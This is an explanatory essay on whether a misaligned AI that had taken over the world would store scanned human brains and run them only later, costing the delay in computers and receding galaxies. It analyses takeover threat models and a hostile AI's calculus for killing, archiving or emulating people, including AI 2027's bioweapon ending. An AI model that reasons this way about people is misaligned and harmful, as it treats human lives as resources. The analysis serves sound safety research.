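# Would a misaligned AI archive human minds after a takeover and run them only later?

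## What is the argument for storing people now and running them later?

After taking control of the world, an AI with good enough technology could scan people's brains, store the scans as data, and later run them on computers as working copies of those people. According to one argument, even an AI that had a use for these copies would wait to run them, perhaps for a very long time, because computers would be worth more to it in the first years after the takeover than at any time afterwards.

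A *takeover* means that misaligned AI systems, which act against what their developers intended, gain effectively all power over Earth against human wishes. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Two of the paper's exclusions also apply here: cases where humans hand power to AIs in return for payment and the AIs largely keep their side of the deal, and cases where emulated humans end up holding a good share of the power. After a takeover in this sense, the AI decides whether a copied person ever runs.

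An *emulation* is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes the aim as replicating all the biological processes of a human brain on a computer. Nobody can yet do anything close to this. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which estimates that just mapping the connections in a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would take twenty electron microscopes running for about five years. The images would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the results would cost another $7–21 billion.

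An *archive* is a stored record of people's brains that is not running. The record can be physical (brain tissue preserved by chemicals or cold) or digital (a file made from a scan). *Deferral* means making the archive now and leaving open whether, and when, to run anyone in it.

An emulation uses computing power for as long as it runs. Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of additions or multiplications on decimal numbers that a machine can do in one second. Running someone uses electricity, and it also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other thing the AI could have done with the same machines.

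### What the AI would be choosing between

After a successful takeover, the AI could leave people alive, run them immediately as emulations, archive them, or let them die and keep no record.

People who stay alive need land, sunlight and a climate that the AI's factories would otherwise wreck. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives two further reasons for an AI not to leave them alone. He points out that Earth's living things would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy. He also thinks that humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real problem for the first. To him, taking humans apart seems easier than policing them forever.

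Still, sparing people may take few of the AI's resources. Redwood Research guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually reach, that keeping people alive in some kind of shelter would take less than that, and that keeping them only as emulations might take closer to a trillionth. According to the forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, humans might likewise survive without power if the AIs endorse human welfare even slightly, as long as their survival takes only materials or computing.

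Redwood Research's least resource-intensive option, keeping people "as just uploads", does not distinguish running emulations from stored scans. The distinction matters for timing because a running emulation continuously ties up hardware that could be used for other things, while a stored one needs space and some maintenance. Similarly, the file for a very large AI model can fit on the drive of a computer that could never run it at a useful speed.

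Keeping no record takes even fewer resources, but it is the only one of the four choices that the AI can never reverse. If it archives people, it can later run, study, sell or erase them. Archiving also removes the threat that worries Soares, since stored people cannot build a rival superintelligence. So an AI that is unsure how humans might be useful has a reason to archive them even before it knows whether it will ever want to run one.

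### The argument step by step

With the choices laid out this way, the case for waiting has five steps.

1. Computing power in the first years after a takeover compounds. The AI uses it to design and build more factories, power plants and computers, and these build more in their turn.
2. Slower growth has a lasting price. Distant galaxies move out of reach while the AI is still getting ready, and rivals, if there are any, claim ground first.
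3. An archive is cheap to keep.
4. A person in an archive does not experience the wait. A life that resumes in a million years is, to the person living it, as good as one that resumes tomorrow.
5. So the AI loses something by running people early and loses nothing by running them late. Waiting dominates.

Numbers from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, illustrate the compounding claim. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) start from the present human economy, which they say doubles about every twenty years. They guess that an autonomous robot economy under superintelligent management would at first double in about a year, and perhaps eventually in weeks. In their scenario, most of the new factories make more manufacturing capacity, and the rest make consumer goods and weapons.

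If an AI reinvests a unit of computing capacity for ten years, it ends up with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, units if capacity doubles every year, and about 1.4 units if capacity doubles every twenty years. Using one computer to run people for the first decade would therefore leave the AI with about a thousand fewer computers in the fast case, and less than half a computer fewer in the slow case. The argument for waiting therefore applies to takeovers that lead straight into explosive growth, and would be weak after a takeover that left the economy growing at today's pace. Even with explosive growth, the loss would be small relative to the whole economy if emulations used only a tiny share of the machines. No economy doubles every year forever, and once growth levels off, using a computer to run people no longer reduces the number of computers the AI will have later.

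Slower growth leads to a lasting loss because space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies away from us. Each of them eventually becomes impossible to reach from here, even at the speed of light, so an AI that launches its probes later reaches fewer galaxies. The loss may be very small in proportion, since Redwood Research guesses that a delay of under a year would lose well below a billionth of the total.

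It is hard to dispute that an archived person does not experience the wait, since nothing in the archive is running. It is less obvious that the person who is eventually run is the same person. *Nectome*, Harms's assessment of a company that preserves brains, assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever they are made of. On that view, a faithful emulation thinks and feels as the original did. Someone who rejects functionalism can still accept that the archive loses nothing by waiting. Only that weaker claim matters for the AI's decision, unless the AI or somebody it deals with cares whether the emulation is the same person.

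The conclusion is stated too strongly. In decision theory, one option dominates another when it does at least as well in every case and better in some. Waiting would dominate only if nothing could go wrong in the meantime, and things could: the archive might decay, or the AI might lose interest. Let *V* be the value to the AI of having run people, *c* the cost of running them at once, and *s* the cost of keeping the archive. Let *p* be the probability that both the archive and the motive last until computing is cheap, and take the cost of running people at that point as close to zero. Running them at once is then worth *V* − *c*, and waiting is worth *pV* − *s*. Waiting is better when

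*c* > (1 − *p*)*V* + *s*

If *p* is 1 and storage takes almost no resources, the AI would wait as long as it gives up anything noticeable by running people early. If *p* is 0.95, it would wait only if that sacrifice exceeds a twentieth of *V*, the total value it gets from running people. If the sacrifice were only a thousandth of *V*, the AI would run them straight away, however fast its economy was growing. So the argument for waiting requires early computing power to be valuable compared with the AI's interest in people multiplied by the risk of losing them.

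The same inequality implies that the argument is strongest for an AI that cares about humans only a little. If *V* is smaller than *c*, running people immediately isn't worthwhile for the AI, so it must choose between archiving them and not preserving them at all. Storing people to run later is then the only way anyone would ever run, and it makes sense for the AI whenever *pV* is larger than *s*. An AI that cared a lot would probably run people immediately.

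### The missing premise

The five steps concern only when to run people, so they apply only to an AI that already has some motive to do so, such as slight concern for humans, curiosity, or the prospect of a sale. If *V* is zero, keeping no record at all uses the fewest resources, however fast the robot economy grows.

Opinions differ widely on how likely such a motive is. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Redwood Research thinks that at least a small motive to keep humans alive is substantially more likely than not, but that estimate applies only partly to running copies of people after they have died.

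The AI's motive for storing people also has to concern those particular people. An AI with a mild taste for something like humans could design new creatures that satisfy the taste better and take less computing to run. Soares expects roughly this. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something somewhat like humans, and he does not count an "optimized" facsimile as sparing us. At best, such an AI would use the archive as source material for designing the new creatures.

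### Where the idea comes from

No paper defends the whole argument. Its parts come from forum posts, physics papers and scenarios written by people who were mostly arguing about something else.

Soares argues that an AI with no feelings about humans either way would kill them, partly because living things contain energy. He says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he was working from memory and had not done the calculation for years. The AI could use that energy for faster thinking, faster engineering or faster probes, and he says that the speedup "translates into extra galaxies" reached before they are too far away. The case for deferral applies the same reasoning to computers. If it is worth burning the biosphere to go faster, then machines that could be designing probes are too valuable to use for emulating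 people.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that a lead of a few days matters mainly when one AI is fighting another. He argued that because an AI would lose so little by sparing humans, even tiny preferences for or against them would determine what happens to them.

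Soares brought up storage in a reply to Christiano. He agreed it was plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, but he went no further. Later in the thread he grouped the idea with other "galaxy-brained" reasons why an AI might spare something of us. He found such reasons relatively implausible, though he said he was not arguing for high confidence against them. He made the concession in passing, and he thinks the question matters little compared with who ends up controlling the universe's resources. His remark is still one of the clearest statements that an AI might keep people in storage without running them. The sale could only happen after the AI had met aliens, which would mean a long wait.

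Essays in favour of brain preservation reached the same conclusion in 2026 from the point of view of the person in the archive. Their readers are deciding whether to have their own brains preserved, so the essays have to say whether it is worth doing if AI goes badly. The hopeful answer is that preserved people take few resources to look after, that an AI civilization might keep them just in case, as a rich family keeps an ancestor's papers, and that aliens might one day trade matter and energy for them. Advocates of this argument have an interest in its being true, as Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI and a lifelong enthusiast for cryonics (the practice of preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), admits of his own work on the subject.

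*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, gives the most concrete picture of an archive after a takeover. In one of its two endings, called "race", a leading American company keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them. The AI's successors come to control the economy, and by 2030 a single system, Consensus-1, has no rivals. It builds factories and solar panels around the remaining human settlements for about three months, then decides that the humans are too much in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival".

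The story then jumps to 2035. Trillions of tons of planetary material orbit the sun as rings of satellites, and datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders cover Earth's surface. The scans are still in a memory bank with the genomes of plants and animals, the only surviving artifacts of an earlier era. Nobody has been revived. The AI has instead engineered human-like creatures that are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves. They spend their days in office-like settings, approving of whatever appears on their screens.

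In this ending the AI archives nearly everyone at once and, five years into a period of explosive growth, has run none of them, as the argument for deferral predicts. But AI 2027 does not make that argument or mention the resources that running people would take. The AI it describes has drives toward research and knowledge, which would explain the scans without any plan to bring anyone back, since "study" might mean only reading the data. The passage also comes from the most speculative part of the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than after it, and they added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later. The brain scans are weak evidence that an AI would make such an archive. They do show that forecasters who had run about 25 tabletop exercises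 and taken comments from more than a hundred people found the idea natural enough to put in a single sentence.

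## How much would running everyone slow an AI's early growth?

How much running everyone straight after a takeover would slow an AI's growth depends on how much computing power eight billion emulations need, how much the AI has, and how quickly that amount grows. By rough estimates, an AI that took over today could not run everyone. After some years of fast growth it could, and not long after that, doing so would slow its growth only slightly.

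### Eight billion emulations

Nobody has measured how much computing an emulation needs. The usual stand-in comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating. In the shorter account on Open Philanthropy's website, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. For eight billion people, that comes to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, called *D* (for demand) below.

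The figure is uncertain. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, Damon Binder takes Carlsmith's plausible range to span four orders of magnitude, which around 10¹⁵ means 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per person. Carlsmith was also estimating what a machine needs to do a person's job as well as the person does, by any method. An emulation has to copy one particular brain, which may need much more arithmetic. On the other hand, an AI that could take over the world might find more efficient ways of running people than any human engineer has thought of. If *D* is off by a factor of ten, the timing shifts by a little over three doublings of the AI's computers.

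### What the AI would start with

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, measures the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, the conversion compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit operations, which are calculations on very short numbers. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second, so in theory one chip could run two people.

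Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) cites a Stanford report's figure of 17.1 million for early 2026. The newest estimate, in Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*, is 20.2 million on 31 March 2026, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. *D* is 200 times larger. If an AI seized all of those chips and used them for nothing else, it could run 40 million people, or one in 200.

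Even that estimate is generous, because programs seldom reach a chip's peak speed and 8-bit numbers may be too coarse for a model of a brain. At a quarter of the peak, 10²² FLOP/s, the stock would run ten million people and fall short of *D* by a factor of 800. Memory could be a worse problem than speed. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells). At one byte per synapse, a person would fill about a hundred terabytes, more than a thousand times an H100's fast memory. An AI would probably want to build machines with far more memory relative to their speed before it ran many people, unless it could compress them heavily.

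Running everyone on today's hardware would take about four billion H100s, counting only arithmetic. Binder estimates that an eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including the building, cooling, power supply and networking. At that price, four billion chips would cost around $210 trillion, six times his figure for all the productive capital in the United States.

The shortfall is shrinking quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Five more years at that pace would take it past *D* without any takeover. The pace can't last forever, because it depends on companies spending a growing share of the economy's money on chips. Still, if the tripling lasted until 2030, an AI that took over that year would start with about two-fifths of *D* rather than a two-hundredth.

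### A covered planet and a star

The supply of power limits how far the stock of chips could grow. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch estimates that those 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. That is about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. Running everyone on chips this efficient would take about 2.7 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), or 330 watts per person. Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts in total.

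Binder calculates that solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. If all of that went to computers, they would get about 2,000 times *D*. But the AI would want most of the power for mines and factories, and if computers got one per cent, they would have about 20 times *D*. A Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors around the sun, could in principle capture nearly all of the sun's output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or around a hundred trillion times *D*, though building it would take time.

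| Computing power | FLOP/s | Compared with *D* |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips in March 2026, at peak speed | 4 × 10²² | 1/200 |
| Solar panels on all land, 1% of the power for computers | 2 × 10²⁶ | 20 times |
| Solar panels on all land, all of the power for computers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2,000 times |
| A Dyson swarm, all of the power for computers | 10³⁹ | 10¹⁴ times |

The figures in the last three rows are based on chips no better than today's, so they are probably too low. A superintelligence would likely improve on chips that human engineers designed.

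### From machines to days

The AI's aim in the early years is to grow, so the natural measure of what it gives up by running everyone is how much later it would reach everything it is growing towards. A ratio of machines is a poor measure of that loss.

Suppose that the AI's computing power *K* grows in proportion to itself at a rate *g*, because each machine helps to make more machines:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK*

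A doubling time of one year corresponds to *g* = ln 2, about 0.69 per year. Now suppose that from some moment *t* the AI sets aside a fixed amount *D* to run people. Those machines no longer help to make anything, so only the rest contribute to growth:

d*K*/d*t* = *g*(*K* − *D*)

The machines that remain, *K* − *D*, still multiply at the rate *g*. They just start from a lower number. The AI falls behind by the time that *K*(*t*) − *D* machines need to grow back into *K*(*t*), which is

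delay = (1/*g*) × ln[*K*(*t*) / (*K*(*t*) − *D*)]

When *K* is much larger than *D*, the delay is approximately *D*/(*gK*(*t*)). For example, an economy that doubles every year takes about five days to grow by one per cent, so giving up one per cent of its machines sets it back by about five days.

With a one-year doubling time, an AI therefore loses about five days if it begins running everyone when it has 100 times *D*, and about 45 seconds if it begins when it has a million times *D*. The delay doesn't grow over time as long as *D* stays fixed, so in the first case, milestones one year and fifty years ahead would both slip by about five days.

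| *K* when the AI starts running everyone | Doublings from the March 2026 stock | Delay if *K* doubles every year | Delay if *K* doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *D* | 8 | growth stops | growth stops |
| 2 times *D* | 9 | 1 year | 2 weeks |
| 10 times *D* | 11 | 8 weeks | 2 days |
| 100 times *D* | 14 | 5 days | 5 hours |
| 1,000 times *D* | 18 | 13 hours | 29 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times *D* | 28 | 45 seconds | 2 seconds |

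If the starting stock were 10²² FLOP/s rather than 4 × 10²², each row would come two doublings later, and the five-day point would be about 16 doublings away.

Until *K* reaches *D*, the AI cannot run everyone. Just above that level, it would be using most of its machines on people and would hardly grow. A few doublings later, running everyone delays its growth by weeks, then days, and each further doubling of *K* halves the delay. The delay is also proportional to the doubling time, so at any given *K*, a faster-growing AI loses less time by running people.

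The AI also gains less and less from waiting. Waiting from 100 times *D* to 200 times *D* saves it about two and a half days. All the waiting after that, whether for a decade or a billion years, can save at most another two and a half. A shortage of computers is therefore a strong reason to wait through the first dozen or so doublings, but almost no reason to wait much longer. If the AI archived people and still hadn't run them after a thousand years, the cause would have to be something else, such as a lack of interest or a plan that only makes sense in the distant future.

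The importance of a five-day delay depends on how many galaxies move out of reach in that time and whether the AI has a rival to beat. The value the AI puts on the delay is *c* in the inequality that determines whether waiting is better. An AI that valued running people more than five days of progress, and had no other reason to wait, would start by about the fourteenth doubling.

The formula doesn't apply if the AI runs more copies of people as it grows. If it kept emulations at one per cent of its machines, it would permanently lose one per cent of its growth rate, and the delay would grow to about ten weeks after twenty doublings. With today's chips, the bottom row of the table would also need several hundred times more power than solar panels on all of Earth's land could supply, so the AI would reach it only with much better chips or after expanding into space. If growth slowed as the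 land filled up, the share of machines needed to run everyone (about a two-thousandth, if every watt went to computers) would be a better measure than the delay.

### How fast would the computers double?

The one-year doubling time in the example is close to what several recent writers expect at first, but estimates run from days to several years. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect growth to speed up in stages. They think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, since workers would be about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times better, and about twice as many people would do manual work. Robots would then replace the workers, and the factories would copy themselves about once a year, whereas the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Later, machines that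 build things on a very small scale could copy themselves in days or weeks.

An AI that killed or archived everyone early would lose the tenfold boost from human workers. It would have to start with whatever robots existed, and there are few so far. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. This is a reason to expect an AI to keep people alive and working until it had enough robots, as the AI in *AI 2027* does for a while.

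Binder models the robot stage in more detail. He uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, to find the fastest rate at which they could all expand together if they reinvested everything they made. He assumes that $30,000 robots and computers running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain replace every worker, and that technology otherwise stays the same. With plants running around the clock except for maintenance, the economy in his model doubles in under eleven months. Slower construction, costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years.

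Growth wouldn't start at that speed, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and not much machinery. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates that energy output, which he considers the best single proxy for the size of the economy, would take about four years to double the first time and a little over two years to double again. He assumes that people go on consuming as much as they do now. An AI that had got rid of the consumers could put that output into growth instead, but it might not gain much. In his model, reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, and scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. Much of what the AI could scrap is housing, which isn't much use for building factories.

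In the third part, Binder lets the AI choose production methods that suit an economy without human workers. It does without offices and payroll departments, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returns to some older methods that needed more labour and less equipment. With these changes, his central estimate is four to eight months. An engineer who commented on the post had estimated about five weeks in his own cruder analysis. He assumed that all the machines were five times smaller, reasoning that most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale.

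Binder's shortest doubling times come from the fourth part, on energy. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would need ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it, and an economy powered by such panels couldn't double much faster than that. Binder designs a system of panels, batteries and power lines to last one year instead of the usual twenty-five, so it needs far less material. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he adds the energy and time needed to build the factories, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. The design relies on perovskite tandem cells, layered solar cells that nobody makes on a large scale yet.

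Fourteen doublings would take fourteen years at one doubling a year, five to nine years at Binder's rate of one every four to eight months, and five months to a little over a year at his fastest rates. The slow first doublings would add a few years to the longer estimates.

All of these are estimates of what an economy could do once AI had automated everything, and Binder describes his own as maximum rates. He says economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

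Economists disagree about this too. Trammell and Korinek, of Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, think that "weak links" would limit this acceleration. In their model, production tasks complement one another, so the ones not yet automated hold back the others. This objection seems stronger for the human economy than for the aftermath of a takeover. An AI able to seize the world and run it without people must already have automated most of the weak links. It may still face slow physical steps, such as curing concrete or raising the yield of a new chip factory.

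### Are computers what limits growth?

The delay formula assumes that more computers always mean faster growth. Binder's results give some reason to doubt that. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output, while construction and machinery together account for more than a third. He also calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. This is about ten days for computing and 1.6 years for electricity from ordinary solar panels, the longest of any sector in the comparison. When a reader suggested that chip-making might hold everything else back, Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the physical capital for that, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories.

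If something other than computing is scarce, the delay is the share of it that the emulations use, divided by *g*. Running everyone takes 2.7 terawatts, which is 15 per cent of the 18 terawatts that the world uses now. If energy is the limit, that would delay the AI's growth by almost three months at a one-year doubling time. After four more doublings of the energy supply, the delay would be about five days. If computing is the limit, the delay falls that low only after fourteen doublings of computing.

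The energy calculation makes the emulations look less demanding than they are, because it leaves out the four billion chips. A fairer version counts all the capital. At Binder's prices, the chips and their data centres cost about $210 trillion. If that is a hundredth of everything the AI owns, running everyone delays its growth by five days. Starting from the productive capital of the United States, about $34 trillion, the AI would reach that point after about nine doublings. An AI that can move resources freely between factories, power stations and computers could therefore run everyone, with the same delay, several doublings earlier than a count of computers alone suggests.

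Some computers might also stand idle, particularly at the start, because the chips that companies had used to serve customers would no longer have any to serve. Binder estimates that the thinking of one full-time worker takes about 0.23 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because people work only about a quarter of the hours in a year. On that estimate, the March 2026 stock of chips could do the thinking of about 175 million workers, but there would be few robots for these AI workers to operate. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. Binder's model has only about 20 million robots after four years.

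If the AI really had no other use for these chips, running people on them would take little more than electricity. The whole March 2026 stock of chips uses less than a thousandth of the world's power, and giving up that much power would delay growth by about nine hours. But those chips could run at most 40 million people, so idle computers might let an AI run some people early, but not everyone.

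The chips probably would not be idle. Binder holds technology fixed, so his 0.5 per cent covers only the thinking that replaces today's workers. It leaves out the research that an AI would surely want to do in its first years, such as designing better robots, chips and solar cells. Extra computing could matter most in research, because a better design raises *g* itself. Diverting computers from research could then set the AI back far more than the formula allows, since it would grow more slowly until the better designs arrived. Trammell and Korinek think that automating research would speed up the transformation, though it may not be enough by itself to bring it about.

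How much running everyone would slow the AI's growth depends on how much additional researchers would help when it already has the equivalent of hundreds of millions. If experiments have to wait for physical equipment, extra thinking adds little, so using some of the computers to run people would barely slow growth. If thinking can replace most of the experiments, computers are the AI's scarcest resource, and running people would slow growth more. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

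The answer could also change as growth speeds up. At a doubling time of a year, chips are a small part of what growth requires. At a doubling time of weeks, Binder thinks robots and chips could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, because they have long supply chains and are hard to make. He also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, he says, computing could slow growth a lot, though he expects this effect to fade quickly as costs fall. In that case, using computers to run people would slow the AI's growth much more, and it would have a better reason to archive them and wait.

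### Running fewer people, or running them slowly

Everything so far assumes that the AI runs all eight billion people at full speed, but it could run fewer people or run them more slowly. Running a thousand people would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the work of about five hundred H100s. Even if the AI started them on the March 2026 stock of computers and computers were its bottleneck, this would delay its growth by only about 19 minutes at a one-year doubling time. An AI that wanted to question some engineers or observe a small sample of humanity would not need to wait for more computers, though it might have to wait for machines with enough memory.

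The AI could also run people briefly. Giving every person one hour of life would occupy the whole March 2026 stock for about eight days. After the stock had doubled a few times, it would take a few hours.

The AI could instead run everyone slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, eight billion people would use a fifth of the stock and delay the AI's growth by about four months. At a millionth, they would need only about 4,000 H100s and delay it by two and a half hours. People wouldn't notice the slowdown, because their thoughts and everything they perceived would slow down together, but at a millionth of normal speed each would live through only about five minutes per decade.

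Running people more slowly reduces the computation needed per second but not the amount of data. Eight billion people at a hundred terabytes each would far exceed any fast memory the AI had early on, so it would have to keep nearly all of them on disks and load them in turn. Copying the data back and forth might well take longer than running the people. Each person would spend almost all of the time as a stored file that wasn't running, just as they would in an archive.

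## What does a delay cost when galaxies are receding?

Running everyone soon after a takeover would delay an AI by between a few seconds and eight weeks, depending on how many computers it had when it began. If the AI wants to settle as much of the universe as it can, its main loss from the delay would be the galaxies that move out of reach before its probes leave.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

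In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far anything leaving Earth could ever travel. The space between galaxies is expanding, and Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. A probe moving along the band makes progress, but the band ahead of it keeps stretching.

According to the standard model of cosmology, the universe's expansion is speeding up, and in the long run the distances between galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. On a map of the galaxies as they are spaced today, a ray of light will then cross only half as much in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, because everything will be twice as far apart. These stretches add up to a finite total, so even light can cross only a limited part of the map, however long it travels.

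Let *a*(*t*) be the size of space at time *t* compared with today. The distance on today's map that light can cover from now on is

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to the end of time

where *c* is here the speed of light. If space were already doubling every 12 billion years, *R* would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. The expansion hasn't quite settled into that pattern, and Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion.

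Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the region of space we can observe now. We see the rest by light that left them long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth today will ever reach them.

The affectable universe will keep shrinking until it contains only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together. Ord calculates that in roughly 150 billion years even light will be unable to travel from one group of galaxies to the next. Two earlier studies he cites estimate about 100 and 175 billion years.

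### What a year costs

Light that leaves a year later covers one light-year less of today's map, so *R* shrinks by one light-year a year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the affectable universe that a year's delay loses is three times the share of the radius:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. His other figure, three galaxies a year, also holds up. He assumes 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years, and at that density a shell one light-year thick around the edge of the affectable universe contains about three.

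Only a very long delay loses much. By Ord's table, a delay of a million years puts 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, a hundred million years 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. He sees no great cause to rush, and thinks a civilization should gladly spend a year preparing if that made its spacecraft faster, its survival more likely or its achievements better by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, if an AI could raise its chance of success by a few parts in a trillion by questioning some people, that would more than make up for a delay of five days.

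A delay puts the same share of the reachable stars out of reach for slow probes as for fast ones. A probe that averages half the speed of light can reach a sphere with half the radius, and that sphere shrinks half as fast. It contains an eighth as many stars, so the number lost is also an eighth as large.

A delay also wastes the starlight that goes uncollected in the meantime. By Ord's figures for the power and number of stars, all the stars in the affectable universe together radiate about one part in 70 trillion of their mass-energy each year. If the AI can release a fair share of that mass-energy, for example by dropping matter into black holes, the lost starlight is negligible compared with the loss from receding galaxies.

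The table applies Ord's rounded rate to delays of different lengths. *D* is the computing power needed to run all eight billion people, and the last three rows assume that the AI's computing power doubles every year.

| Delay | What might cause it | Share of the affectable universe lost | Stars lost, out of 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Keeping everyone alive, if that turned out to be unusually hard | 200 parts in a trillion | 200 billion |
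| 1 month | Keeping Earth livable, by Christiano's guess | 17 parts in a trillion | 17 billion |
| 5 days | Running everyone once the AI has 100 times *D* | 3 parts in a trillion | 3 billion |
| 13 hours | The same at 1,000 times *D* | 0.3 parts in a trillion | 300 million |
| 45 seconds | The same at 1,000,000 times *D* | 0.0003 parts in a trillion | 300,000 |

If the affectable universe has 10²³ stars, every number in the last column is a hundred times larger.

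At three galaxies a year, a five-day delay loses about a twenty-fourth of a galaxy on average. But an AI would lose galaxies whole, because a probe that reaches the near edge of one can go on to settle the rest. Most five-day delays would therefore lose nothing, and roughly one in 24 would lose a galaxy. The true chance is a little lower, because galaxies come in clusters, which go out of reach together.

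### The estimates in the debate

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts the fraction an AI gains by killing humans between a trillionth and a billionth. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to a delay of between about two days and five years. Christiano guesses in the same comment that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", which is near the bottom of that range. He thinks that people who expect AI to develop as fast as MIRI expects should guess hours or days.

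Redwood Research similarly estimates that keeping physical humans alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Its figure of about a trillionth for keeping people only as emulations corresponds to the two-day delay. If the number of computers doubles every year, an AI that started running everyone after about sixteen doublings from the March 2026 stock would lose two days. A trillionth is therefore a reasonable estimate for an AI that waits that long, but too low for one that starts as soon as it can. An AI that began at ten times *D*, around the eleventh doubling, would lose eight weeks, or about 30 trillionths.

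The same arithmetic applies to the extra galaxies that Soares expects an AI to gain by burning the biosphere. At three galaxies a year, the AI would have to save about four months to reach one more galaxy on average. Running everyone at 100 times *D* would delay it by only five days.

Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and he says that most societies would spend much more than that on goals as minor as treating fictional characters well. On the same scale, a five-day delay would cost humanity as a whole less than $300 a year.

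By this comparison, even a weak interest in people could be enough if the AI divides its resources among many goals, roughly as a society does. But an AI might care only about the total amount of one thing. Three billion stars would then be a lot to give up, because it could have used each of them to get more of that thing.

### A share of the universe or a number of stars

Suppose running everyone always takes 2.7 terawatts, as it would on today's chips. That is 15 per cent of the power humanity now uses, but only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the sun's output. By Ord's estimates, it is about 7 × 10⁻²⁶ of the power a civilization could collect from the Milky Way and 7 × 10⁻³⁵ of what one could collect from the affectable universe. So as the AI grows, the share of its power needed to run everyone falls to almost nothing.

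The cost in watts doesn't fall. Each watt might even be worth more to the AI later, because a more advanced AI would presumably get more out of it. But better computers would also need less power to run a person, so the two effects should largely cancel.

Separately, a delay puts some stars permanently out of reach. An AI that runs people later loses fewer stars, whichever way it counts. It loses billions only if it starts running people very early.

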